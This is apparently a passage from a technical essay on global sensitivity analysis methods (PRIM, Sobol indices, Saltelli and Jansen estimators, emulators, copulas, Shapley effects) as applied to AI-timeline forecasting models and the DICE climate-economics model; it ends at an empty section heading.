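Filtering compares parameters one or two at a time, while scenario discovery searches for a combination of ranges, such as "X₁ above 0.5 and X₂ above 0.5", within which the outcome is common. Ford and colleagues describe an early version done by eye. In some of 100 runs of an American energy model, the average price of energy unexpectedly fell. The analysts found that those runs had two things in common: cheap synthetic-fuel plants and oil companies eager to invest in them.

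Algorithms now do the search. A widely used one, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box that contains all the runs. It repeatedly removes a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the box's density, the share of its runs that reach the outcome. The analyst decides when to stop by weighing density against coverage, the share of all outcome runs that lie in the box. For X₁ + X₂ > 1, the box with both parameters above 0.5 has a density of 100 percent and a coverage of 50 percent. Lowering both limits to 0.25 raises coverage to 87.5 percent and cuts density to 78 percent. No box fits this outcome well because its boundary is diagonal. Some versions of the algorithm rotate the axes first to handle such boundaries.

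Policy analysts developed the method for cases where people can't agree on probabilities. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes it as a search for plausible future conditions that may lead to unacceptable policy outcomes, so that decision-makers can hedge against them. Suppose a government needs 18 months to set up an AI licensing system. The analyst spreads runs over every range anyone considers plausible, marks those with a takeoff shorter than 18 months and searches for a box that holds most of the marked runs. Two officials who give that box probabilities of 5 and 50 percent can still agree on where it is, and on which measurements would show that the world was entering it. The share of runs inside the box isn't a probability, because the analyst chose how to spread the runs.

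### Wide ranges and high rankings

All the rankings in this section depend on the ranges that somebody chose. Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea give the formula for a common measure of importance, the standardised regression coefficient:

coefficient = slope × (standard deviation of the parameter / standard deviation of the output)

The model determines the slope, but whoever chose the parameter's distribution determined its standard deviation. In the model Y = X₁ + X₂, both parameters have the same slope, but if the range of X₁ is twice as wide, X₁ accounts for 80 percent of the variance.

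Kwa's ranking for METR shows both influences. The top two parameters, β and automation slowness, have wide ranges, with maximums 3.3 and 2.8 times their minimums. The combined returns to labour and compute range only from 0.8 to 1, so their modest effect may partly reflect Kwa's confidence about them. Labour's share of those returns ranges from 0.12 to 0.35, which is proportionally about as wide as the range for automation slowness, yet it has little effect on the date. Kwa attributes this to labour and compute both growing quickly in the model, so that it makes little difference which of them counts for more.

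A high rank can therefore mean that the model responds strongly to a parameter or that the parameter's value is very uncertain. A ranking that combines the two is useful for deciding what to research. Understanding the model requires separating them, for example by repeating the analysis with every range equally wide in proportion. Forecasters can also disagree about the ranges. Kwa reports that David Rein would put automation slowness between 2.1 and 4.2. If the distribution kept its shape, that narrower range would cut the parameter's variance by about 40 percent without any change to the model.

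## How do variance-based methods measure interactions?

Variance-based methods divide the variance of the output into a part for each parameter, a part for each pair, and so on up to a part for all the parameters at once. They can therefore detect interactions that rank correlation and the Smirnov statistic miss. For example, in the product Y = X₁ × X₂, with both parameters spread evenly around zero, those two measures are both zero for each parameter, although the parameters together cause all the variation. Each part's share of the variance is called a Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, who worked out the form that most analysts use. Dividing the variance this way requires the parameters to be independent.

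### Splitting the variance

Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014), in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, start by writing the model as a sum:

f(x₁, …, xₖ) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₖ(x₁, …, xₖ)

Here f₀ is the average output over all parameter values. To find fᵢ, the analyst fixes parameter i at some value, averages the output over all the other parameters, and subtracts f₀:

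fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[Y | Xᵢ = xᵢ] − f₀

The E stands for an average, and the bar means "given that". For a pair, the analyst fixes both parameters, averages over the rest, and subtracts whatever the separate effects already explain:

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[Y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Xⱼ = xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

This remainder is the interaction between the two. Interactions among three or more are defined the same way. The last term is whatever difference is left, so the terms add up exactly to the model.

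Every term after f₀ averages to zero over each of its own parameters. Since the parameters are independent, it follows that no two terms are correlated, and the variances of uncorrelated terms add up:

Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ

A model with 33 parameters has about 8.6 billion such parts, and nobody estimates them all. Analysts usually settle for two numbers per parameter.

### The first-order index and the total index

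The first-order index is the share of the variance that a parameter explains by itself:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The first-order index Sᵢ is the fraction by which the output's variance would fall if we learned the true value of parameter i, averaged over the values the parameter might take. If all parameters are equally hard to measure, the one with the largest Sᵢ is therefore the best to learn about first.

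The total index covers everything that involves the parameter, including its interactions:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs but Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total index Tᵢ is the average share of the output variance that remains when every parameter except i is known. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) defines it equivalently as one minus the share that all the other parameters explain together. If the total index is zero, the analyst can fix the parameter anywhere in its range without changing the output. A first-order index of zero doesn't justify this, because the parameter may still affect the output through interactions.

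The difference between Tᵢ and Sᵢ measures those interactions. The first-order indices of all parameters add up to 1 if the model is additive and to less than 1 otherwise. The total indices can add up to more than 1, because an interaction between two parameters counts towards the total index of each.

The product Y = X₁ × X₂ is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose both parameters have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each has a variance of 0.25. The sum is then:

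X₁X₂ = 1 + (X₁ − 1) + (X₂ − 1) + (X₁ − 1)(X₂ − 1)

The two middle terms each have a variance of 0.25, and the last term has a variance of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. If both means are 0 instead, the middle terms vanish, because fixing X₁ at any value and averaging over X₂ gives zero.

| | Both means 1 | Both means 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from X₁ alone | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance from X₂ alone | 0.25 | 0 |
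| Variance from the interaction | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Total variance | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| First-order index of each parameter | 0.444 | 0 |
| Share due to the interaction | 0.111 | 1 |
| Total index of each parameter | 0.556 | 1 |

When both parameters have a mean of 0, learning either one alone doesn't reduce the expected variance, but learning both removes it. Someone who chose research projects by first-order index therefore wouldn't fund research on either one. Calculating an index for the pair, treated as a single input, solves this problem.

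The model and the variance from the interaction are the same in both columns, but the interaction's share of the total variance rises from 11 percent to 100 percent because the means differ. A claim that "interactions cause 11 percent of the variance" therefore depends on the chosen distributions as well as the model.

### Indices for two AI questions

The uplift formula is also a product, of the doubling time and the number of doublings still to go. Suppose every value in the ranges of the tornado chart is equally likely, and ignore the correlation between today's uplift and its growth rate. The indices are then:

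| Parameter | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Today's uplift | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Uplift at the milestone | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The doubling time ranks first here, whereas today's uplift ranked first in the tornado chart. The long bar for today's uplift came from a single extreme value, 1.04, and only about one draw in twenty has an uplift below 1.2.

Interactions account for 5 percent of the variance in the wait, but for 17 of the 79 months in the slowest case. Variance averages over the whole range, so interactions with a small share of it can still matter for extreme outcomes.

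Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculated first-order indices for a yes-or-no output. The question is whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, meaning that AI progress keeps accelerating even though computing power and the number of human researchers stay fixed. In this model, two things must both improve fast enough. One is capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The other is efficiency, the amount of research that AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks. For efficiency the condition is

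growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs > 1

and the condition for capability has the same denominator. Tadepalli drew six inputs independently, 200,000 times, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of the draws. Recording "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 gives the output a variance, p(1 − p), that the analyst can split like any other.

Efficiency growth has a first-order index of 0.45, growth in research inputs has 0.11, and the other four inputs have 0.05 combined. These add up to 0.61, which leaves 0.39 for interactions. Tadepalli reports that learning all the inputs except efficiency growth would remove 24 percent of the variance. The total index of efficiency growth is therefore 0.76, including 0.31 from its interactions.

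Whether parameters interact can depend on how the analyst defines the output. Most of this interaction arises because the output is yes-or-no. In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, no explosion occurs, so the other inputs make no difference. In the fastest fifth, an explosion occurs in 85 percent of draws, and the other inputs determine which. If the output were instead the logarithm of the efficiency ratio, one growth rate would be subtracted from the other, and the two wouldn't interact.

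Tadepalli concludes that better measurement of efficiency growth is the most valuable step towards an answer. Efficiency growth ranks first largely because its range is wide, as with the top parameter in Kwa's ranking. The efficiency ratio is equally sensitive to a given percentage change in research inputs, but efficiency growth runs from 0.42 to 2.02 per year and research inputs only from 0.64 to 1.15. It is fair to rank research projects on this basis, since published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about ten.

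### Estimating the indices from two tables

The most direct way to apply the definitions is to fix one parameter at many values in turn and run a full Monte Carlo sample at each, but this is wasteful. Anderson and colleagues estimate that it takes N × k² runs, where N is the sample size and k is the number of parameters. For 33 parameters and N = 1,000, that is more than a million runs.

The standard design, due to Saltelli, needs far fewer. The analyst draws two independent tables of parameter values, A and B, each with N rows and one column per parameter. For each parameter i, the analyst then makes another table, Cᵢ, by copying B and replacing column i with the column from A. The model runs once for every row of every table. For the product, one row might look like this:

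| Table | X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.84 |
| C₁ | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.10 |
| C₂ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |

B and C₁ differ only in X₁, so the difference of 1.26 between their outputs must come from X₁. A and C₁ share only X₁, so the difference of 0.90 between their outputs comes from the other inputs.

The formulas rely on the fact that half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance. Applied to B and Cᵢ, this gives the variance that remains when everything but parameter i is known. Applied to A and Cᵢ, it gives the variance that remains when only parameter i is known. Michiel Jansen's estimators are therefore:

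Tᵢ ≈ Σ (y_B − y_Cᵢ)² / [2N × Var(Y)]

Sᵢ ≈ 1 − Σ (y_A − y_Cᵢ)² / [2N × Var(Y)]

According to *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), they are more stable and vary less between samples than the alternatives, particularly in strongly non-linear models. For small first-order indices, though, a formula of Saltelli's works better:

Sᵢ ≈ Σ y_A × (y_Cᵢ − y_B) / [N × Var(Y)]

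If parameter i has no effect, y_Cᵢ and y_B are identical in every row, and the estimate is exactly zero. Jansen's first-order formula would typically be off by about 0.045 with N = 1,000 and a normally distributed output. That is a serious error in a model with 33 parameters, where most first-order indices are bound to be small. The R package documented in *sensobol* (2021) uses Saltelli's formula by default for first-order indices and Jansen's for total indices.

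Both indices are estimated from a sample. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) points out that the estimates can even put a parameter's total index below its first-order index, which is impossible for the true values. Analysts therefore resample the rows many times and recalculate the indices to get an interval for each. A more elaborate design, with more than two base tables, brought no improvement in the tests reported in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022), because the extra comparisons reused the same parameter values instead of adding new ones.

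Tables A and B and the k mixed tables each take N runs, so the total is N × (k + 2). For 33 parameters and N = 1,000, that is 35,000 runs, compared with 680 for Morris's method and 67 for a tornado chart. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a developer of the AI Futures Model reported that one run took around a second. At that speed, 35,000 runs would take nearly ten hours on one processor, or about an hour on ten, because the runs are independent. The same runs can be used to analyze every output of the model. With the same N, Kwa's eight-parameter model would need only 10,000 runs.

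This is feasible for any forecasting group, but N = 1,000 is at the low end. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) used N = 100,000 for a simple model of the climate and the economy. With 33 parameters and a second per run, that would take 40 days.

### Fewer runs

When a model is slow, the analyst can replace it with an emulator, a statistical approximation fitted to a modest number of runs of the model. The two-table procedure then uses the emulator, which can produce millions of results in the time the model takes to produce a few.

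*Global sensitivity analysis using the ultra-low resolution Energy Exascale Earth System Model* reports indices for ten parameters of a compute-intensive climate model from 139 runs, each covering 75 simulated years. The emulator was a Gaussian process, which predicts the output at a new point from the results at nearby points and estimates the error of that prediction. The two-table design with N = 1,000 would have taken 12,000 runs.

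Polynomial chaos, another kind of emulator, doesn't need the two tables. It represents the model as a weighted sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under the chosen input distributions. Each squared weight is a piece of the variance, so the analyst only has to add up the pieces that belong to each parameter. *Uncertainty quantification of coal seam gas production prediction using Polynomial Chaos* (2017) describes the extra computation as negligible.

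An emulator can predict a model's results better than it reproduces the model's sensitivities. Holmes, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Emulating the Global Change Analysis Model with Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to imitate GCAM, a large model of energy, land, water and climate, and it ran at least a thousand times faster. Its predictions matched GCAM's with a median R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement, but R² fell to 0.812 for the sensitivity of individual outputs to individual inputs. The sensitivities agreed better when averaged over regions, years or types of output, with an R² of 0.989 or more. An analyst who relies on an emulator should therefore check its sensitivities, as well as its predictions, against some runs of the original model.

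The option that takes the least computation is to reuse saved Monte Carlo runs. Anderson and colleagues recommend sorting the runs by one parameter and dividing them into groups with similar values. The average output in each group approximates E[Y | Xᵢ], and the variance of these averages, divided by the total variance, approximates the first-order index. Kwa's analysis for METR came close to this but used conditional medians. Using means instead would have given first-order indices from the same runs.

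Small groups make the index too high, because chance alone moves their averages. The excess is at most about the number of groups divided by the number of runs. With 10,000 runs in 50 groups it is 0.005, which hardly matters, but with 100 runs in 20 groups it is 0.2.

Sorting gives the overall size of the interactions, which is one minus the sum of the first-order indices. If that number is small, the analyst may not need the longer procedure for total indices. Total indices require runs that differ in only one parameter, and a random sample of a 33-parameter model contains none, so sorting can't produce them.

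### Where variance misleads

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a few very large values can dominate it. Predicted dates for AI milestones tend to have a long tail of late values. With the parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the AI Futures Model gave a median arrival date in late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. A run that gives a date of 2062 contributes about a hundred times as much to the variance as one that gives a date three years from the mean.

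Suppose, for example, that 95 percent of runs reach a milestone at dates spread evenly from 2028 to 2038, and X₁ alone determines the date within that range. X₂ determines whether a run belongs to the other 5 percent, all of which reach the milestone in 2060. X₂ then has a first-order index of 0.81, although it makes no difference to the date in 19 runs out of 20. This index is useful to someone who wants to know what would delay AI by decades, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to prepare for 2029 or 2036, because the difference between those dates depends only on X₁.

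The problem is worse if the 5 percent of runs never reach the milestone, because they then have no date, and nothing in the model determines how the analyst should treat them. If the simulation stops in 2100 and the analyst records 2100 for these runs, the index of X₂ rises to 0.96. If the analyst drops them, the index falls to zero, and X₂ appears to have no effect even though it is the only parameter that can prevent the milestone.

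The simplest remedy is to study whether the milestone arrives by a given date. A run in which it never arrives counts as a "no", and it makes no difference when the simulation stops. The first-order indices of X₁ and X₂ are 0.90 and 0.05 for arrival by 2033, but 0 and 1 for arrival by 2045. The analyst should therefore repeat the calculation for several dates, which takes no extra runs. The analyst should also expect more interaction than the arrival dates themselves would show, as in Tadepalli's model.

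Taking the logarithm of the wait also reduces the influence of very long waits. But the indices then refer to proportional changes in the wait, and some interactions disappear because the logarithm turns products into sums.

Another approach gives up variance and compares whole distributions. Emanuele Borgonovo's delta measures how much the distribution of the output changes, on average, when the value of one parameter becomes known:

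δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f_Y(y) − f_Y|Xᵢ(y)| dy ]

Here f_Y is the probability density of the output and f_Y|Xᵢ is its density once the parameter's value is known. The integral is the area between the two curves. Delta runs from 0 to 1, and it is 0 only if the output and the parameter are independent. Anderson and colleagues stress that delta stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the results, such as taking logarithms. A long tail therefore can't dominate delta.

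PAWN compares cumulative distributions instead of densities. The analyst fixes a parameter at several values and uses the Smirnov statistic to compare the output's distribution at each value with its distribution when the parameter varies. This suits arrival dates well because runs that never reach the milestone need no invented date, and the cumulative curve just levels off below 100 percent. Tang and Pianosi, in *An input–output sensitivity analysis of climate–economy integrated assessment models*, applied PAWN to the published results of three climate–economy models used by financial institutions to find out why the models give different projections for the same temperature target and social and economic inputs.

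Both measures detect the parameters of the product when their means are 0, even though their first-order indices are zero. If X₁ is close to zero then Y must be too, so learning X₁ changes the distribution of Y without changing its mean. But neither measure shows how much of a parameter's influence comes from interactions, and Sobol indices are still better for that.

### What global analysis found in climate economics

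Climate economists have already used these methods on DICE, a model by William Nordhaus that is about as large as the AI Futures Model. DICE links economic growth, carbon emissions, warming and the economic damage from warming. Nordhaus tested it in 2008 by choosing eight parameters that he and others considered important and changing them one at a time.

Butler, Reed and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, ran a full Sobol analysis of the 2007 version of the DICE model. They built a simulation that kept the climate policy fixed instead of adapting it to each new set of parameters. Reed (2012), in *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model*, reports that the analysis used 31 parameters and more than 8 million runs. The table shows the results for the total cost of climate damage and emission cuts if governments delay the cuts.

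| Parameter | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the damage function | 11% | 59% |
| Climate sensitivity (warming from doubled CO₂) | 8% | 46% |
| Savings rate | 6% | 38% |
| Initial growth of productivity | 4% | 31% |
| Limit on world population | 3% | 22% |
| Initial change in carbon intensity | 1% | 14% |

The damage exponent sets how steeply damage rises with temperature. It explains about a ninth of the variance by itself, but more than half when its interactions with other parameters are included. The six first-order indices add up to only 33 percent of the variance.

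The total indices add up to 210 percent, which rules out a model where parameters interact only in pairs. In such a model, each interaction would be counted twice, once for each parameter in the pair, so the sum could be at most 33 + 2 × 67 = 167 percent. Some interactions must therefore involve three or more parameters, and testing every pair would still miss part of what drives the cost.

The pattern changes with the policy. Under a strategy that limits warming to 2°C, the savings rate has a first-order index of 34 percent and a total index of 48 percent. The total index of climate sensitivity falls to 18 percent, probably because early emissions cuts leave less climate damage for the other parameters to multiply. The number and strength of interactions also changed over time. Butler and colleagues compared their results with Nordhaus's tests and concluded that changing a few preselected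 parameters one at a time can misclassify the important ones and misdirect research money.

These costs also have a heavy tail. *Inaction and climate stabilization uncertainties lead to severe economic risks* (2014), by the same team, puts the cost of limiting CO₂ to twice its pre-industrial level at $1.2 trillion when every parameter is at its reference value. The cost was higher in more than 90 percent of the runs and exceeded $60 trillion in the worst one. Sensitivity indices for such an output mostly describe what causes the high-cost runs.

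Anderson and colleagues reused Nordhaus's eight parameters and their distributions, and found interactions that his tests couldn't have shown. One of the eight is the price of a "backstop", a clean technology that could replace all fossil fuels. When Nordhaus moved this price by up to six standard deviations, the social cost of carbon (the economic harm from one more ton of emissions) stayed at about $28, so the price would have had no bar on a tornado chart. Yet its interaction with productivity growth was the strongest of any affecting the social cost of carbon.

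The result was similar for global emissions in 2105. Changing either climate sensitivity or the size of climate damage by one standard deviation had moved emissions by about 1 percent, but these two parameters had the strongest interaction of any pair for emissions. Their interaction reduced emissions when both were low and raised them when both were high. Interactions between pairs accounted for 42 percent of the variance in the social cost of carbon and 61 percent of the variance in emissions.

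They then varied all 51 of DICE's inputs by up to 10 percent in either direction and ranked them by delta, using 10,000 runs. None of Nordhaus's eight parameters ranked first for any of the five outputs they studied. The elasticity of capital, which sets how much extra output comes from extra investment, had the most influence on the social cost of carbon, and the damage exponent had the most influence on emissions.

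This is weaker evidence against Nordhaus's choice of parameters than it looks. Giving every input an equal range of 10 percent measures how strongly the model responds to each one, but he chose parameters partly for how uncertain they were. Economists know some of the other 43 inputs quite well, while nobody knows climate sensitivity to within 10 percent. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) tests DICE under many alternative input distributions, most of them with an emulator in place of the model. Climate sensitivity was robustly the most important input by first-order index.

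## What changes when parameters are correlated?

The variance shares in the previous section require independent parameters. Beliefs about AI progress are rarely independent, because forecasters base many of their guesses on the same few surveys and benchmarks. Ignoring these correlations can give a forecast the wrong spread, and accounting for them changes what the sensitivity indices mean.

### Wider and narrower forecasts

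If two parameters have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, then

Var(X₁ ± X₂) = σ₁² + σ₂² ± 2ρσ₁σ₂

A positive correlation between two parameters widens a forecast when both move the output in the same direction, and narrows it when they move the output in opposite directions. For example, if two parameters each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, their sum has a variance of 3.6 and their difference has a variance of 0.4. Both variances would be 2 if the parameters were independent.

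Correlation between the parameters widens the forecast in the uplift formula. A low uplift today and a long doubling time both lengthen the wait, and anyone who believes the first has reason to expect the second. Suppose today's uplift is either 1.5 or 3, the doubling time is either 3.5 or 6.5 months, and the Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20. If the two parameters are independent, the wait has a mean of 21.2 months and a standard deviation of 8.2. If the low uplift goes with the long doubling time 90% of the time, and the high uplift goes with the short one 90% of the time, the standard deviation rises to 10.8 months. The mean also rises, to 22.4 months, because the parameters interact, whereas correlation would not change the mean in an additive model.

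Weak correlations add up when there are many parameters. The sum of 33 independent parameters with a variance of 1 each has a variance of 33. If every pair has a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 138.6, so the standard deviation roughly doubles. This case is extreme because all 33 parameters move the output in the same direction, but it shows why an analyst can't dismiss correlations one by one for being small. The problem also affects models that multiply the probabilities of successive steps towards catastrophe.

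### Drawing correlated values

The most informative way to include a correlation is to model its cause. In the uplift example, programmers may have overstated AI's contribution in the later of Anthropic's surveys. The analyst can make the size of that overstatement a parameter and calculate both today's uplift and the doubling time from it. In the table, this parameter is the factor by which the later survey inflated (uplift − 1).

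| Overstatement in the later survey | Today's uplift | Doubling time (months) | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 times | 2 | 3.5 | 14.9 |
| 6 times | 1.5 | 7.0 | 36.7 |

The expert only has to judge how much programmers exaggerate, which somebody could investigate empirically. But this works only if the expert knows why the parameters are linked.

An analyst can use conditional elicitation without knowing why two parameters are correlated. The analyst asks for a distribution of today's uplift, then for a distribution of the doubling time if today's uplift is 1.5, and another if it is 3. Each run draws an uplift and then a doubling time from the matching distribution. The questions are easy to understand, but their number grows quickly. If two parameters have three possible values each, a third parameter that depends on both needs nine distributions.

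Ronald Iman and William Conover published a method that takes less work in 1982. The analyst draws values for each parameter independently, then draws a reference table of normally distributed numbers with the desired correlations. The analyst then reorders each parameter's values so that their ranks match those in the corresponding column of the table. Each parameter keeps the same values and only their pairing changes, so a Latin hypercube sample keeps its even spread over each parameter's range.

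With this method, the expert estimates a rank correlation for each pair of parameters, and 33 parameters have 528 pairs. The estimates also have to be consistent. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Few people have intuitions about correlation coefficients, so it may be better to ask, "If the first parameter is above its median, how likely is the second to be above its median?" With normally distributed parameters, an answer of two in three implies a correlation of 0.5, and an answer of 80 percent implies about 0.8.

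According to its code notes, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* lets users set rank correlations in a tab of the input spreadsheet before a Monte Carlo run. The code can also do a rough form of conditioning by producing nine scenarios that combine conservative, best-guess and aggressive parameter choices with short, best-guess and long timelines.

A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one:

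F(x₁, x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂))

Here F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative distributions of the two parameters, F is their joint distribution, and C is the copula. The expert has to judge the pattern of the dependence as well as its strength. In a Gaussian copula, which reordering by normal scores approximately reproduces, the dependence fades at the extremes, so the higher one parameter is, the less it helps predict whether the other is equally extreme. Other copulas keep the dependence strong there. The choice of copula matters most for the probability of extreme outcomes, where forecasters have the least evidence for choosing one.

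### Combinations that cannot happen

Independent sampling can also produce runs that contradict known facts. In the Full Takeoff Model, it is conceivable that full automation requires 10²⁹ operations, and also that it requires a million times as many operations as 20 percent automation. Together, these values imply that 10²³ operations would be enough for AI to do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks. By the time Davidson published the model, developers had trained systems with more than ten times that amount, and those systems couldn't do 20 percent of all cognitive tasks.

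Some combinations of parameter values are arithmetically impossible. The AI Futures Model divides a company's computing power among training, experiments and running automated coders. If an analyst drew the three shares independently, many runs would use more than 100 percent of the computing power.

Throwing out the bad runs is simple, but it changes the distributions the expert supplied. For instance, discarding runs with a low requirement and a wide gap raises the average requirement in the remaining runs. Choosing parameters that can't conflict is usually better. An analyst could draw the effective compute for 20 percent automation from values above what developers have already used, draw the gap separately, and multiply the two to get the requirement for full automation.

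### Why the indices stop adding up

Correlation makes the Sobol indices look strange even for a sum of two parameters. The table uses normally distributed parameters with standard deviations of 1.

| | Sum or difference, independent | Sum, correlation 0.8 | Difference, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| First-order index of each parameter | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total index of each parameter | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

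When the model adds the two parameters, their first-order indices sum to 1.8, because learning either parameter also reveals most of the other. Each parameter's total index is smaller than its first-order index, which can't happen with independent parameters. When the model instead subtracts one parameter from the other, the total indices are far larger than the first-order ones. An analyst who assumed independence would mistake this for a strong interaction, although subtraction involves none.

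Sobol's decomposition fails here because its terms are no longer uncorrelated. In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) apply a generalised version to a linear model. For the sum above, this version gives separate effects of 1.8X₁ and 1.8X₂ and an "interaction" of −0.8X₁ − 0.8X₂. These terms still add up to X₁ + X₂, but their variances add up to 8.8 instead of 3.6. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that the decomposition is no longer unique, so the indices aren't percentages of explained variance.

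The two-table procedure also fails, because swapping a column between independent samples destroys its correlation with the other columns. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) avoids this by drawing the replaced values from their conditional distribution, given the values that stay. The analyst therefore needs to know those conditional distributions, or at least how to sample from them.

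### Rival repairs

The most modest fix is to group correlated parameters so that the groups are independent of one another, and calculate an index for each group. Everything in the previous section then still applies. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, consider this unsatisfactory because analysts may need indices for individual parameters. But it seems a reasonable first step for a model of AI progress, since a forecaster may care more about whether "AI research skill" matters than about which of the six parameters describing it does.

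Sergei Kucherenko and colleagues kept the original definitions of the first-order and total indices and worked out how to estimate them when parameters are dependent. The table above shows these indices. A parameter's first-order index now also includes the effect of what its value implies about the other parameters, so the difference between the two indices reflects both interaction and correlation.

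Thierry Mara and Stefano Tarantola separate correlation from interaction with four indices per parameter. The "full" first-order and total indices include everything a parameter shares with the others through correlation. The "independent" first-order and total indices include only the part that can't be predicted from the others. For the correlated sum, both full indices are 0.9 and both independent indices are 0.1. The first-order and total indices are equal within each pair, so there is no interaction, and the gap between the pairs is due entirely to correlation. This is the most informative of the repairs, but 33 parameters would have 132 indices, and Iooss and Prieur call the estimation of two of the four "rather cumbersome".

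Shapley effects give each parameter a single number. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are parameters and the earnings are explained variance. For any set A of parameters, let

v(A) = Var(E[Y | X_A]) / Var(Y)

This is the expected share of the variance that disappears when someone learns every parameter in A. Now suppose that someone learns the parameters one after another. The Shapley effect of parameter i is the extra share that disappears at its turn, averaged over all k! possible orders:

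Shᵢ = (1/k!) Σ [v(i and those learned before it) − v(those learned before it)]

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. Owen and Prieur point out that another set of indices, built on the generalised decomposition, can give a parameter negative importance, which would rank it below a parameter that has no effect on the output. Those indices also require every combination of individually possible values to be possible. The compute shares would violate this requirement, but it does not apply to Shapley effects.

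Shapley effects take a lot of computation if done exactly, because v(A) has to be calculated for every possible set of parameters. Sampling the orders at random reduces this to (k + 1) × N runs, or 34,000 for N = 1,000, about the same as the two-table design. Shapley effects can't separate interaction from correlation. Each parameter has a Shapley effect of 0.5 in both the correlated sum and the correlated difference, the same as if the parameters were independent.

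### Credit for a parameter that does nothing

The sharpest disagreement about Shapley effects concerns the model Y = X₁, with a second parameter, X₂, that doesn't appear in the equation but has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. For example, X₁ could be today's AI uplift and X₂ the revenue of AI companies.

If someone learns X₁ first, all the variance disappears and X₂ has nothing to add. If they learn X₂ first, 0.8² = 64 percent of the variance disappears, and X₁ removes the remaining 36 percent. Averaging the two orders gives:

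| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.64 |
| Total index | 0.36 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Owen and Prieur defend this kind of result with the case of two parameters that determine each other exactly. Y is then a function of either one alone, so they think it reasonable to give both equal credit, even if the equation contains only one of them or gives one a coefficient a million times larger than the other's. X₂ gets less credit when the correlation is lower. Iooss and Prieur also accept the result, and argue that a Shapley effect near zero is a safe sign that a parameter can be fixed, because it rules out influence through correlation as well as through the equation.

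Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, argue that a parameter outside the model should get a share of zero. Shapley effects can give it a positive share, a problem other researchers had named "Shapley's joke". The shares in Herin and colleagues' alternative, proportional marginal effects, also add up to 1 but depend on what each parameter contributes beyond the others. With two parameters, the shares are proportional to the total indices, so X₁ gets 1 and X₂ gets 0. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) likewise warns that giving outside parameters a share can be counter-productive when deciding which parameters to fix.

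Part of the disagreement is over what "fixing" means. Iooss and Prieur assume that an analyst who fixes X₂ then draws X₁ from its distribution given that value, which narrows the forecast. Herin and colleagues want to identify parameters that the equation doesn't use. X₂ is one of them, so Y doesn't change if an analyst replaces X₂ with a constant in the code and leaves the distribution of X₁ alone.

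Someone choosing what to measure should treat X₂ as important, because revenue figures may be much easier to get than a good uplift study, and in this example they would remove 64 percent of the variance. Someone simplifying the code, or asking what would happen if a government changed X₂ without affecting X₁, should treat X₂ as having no effect. The Shapley effect of 0.32 suits neither purpose. It divides credit for the variance fairly between the parameters, but forecasters seldom need to do that. They would do better to publish the first-order and total indices and say which correlations they assumed.

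### Short timelines and fast takeoff

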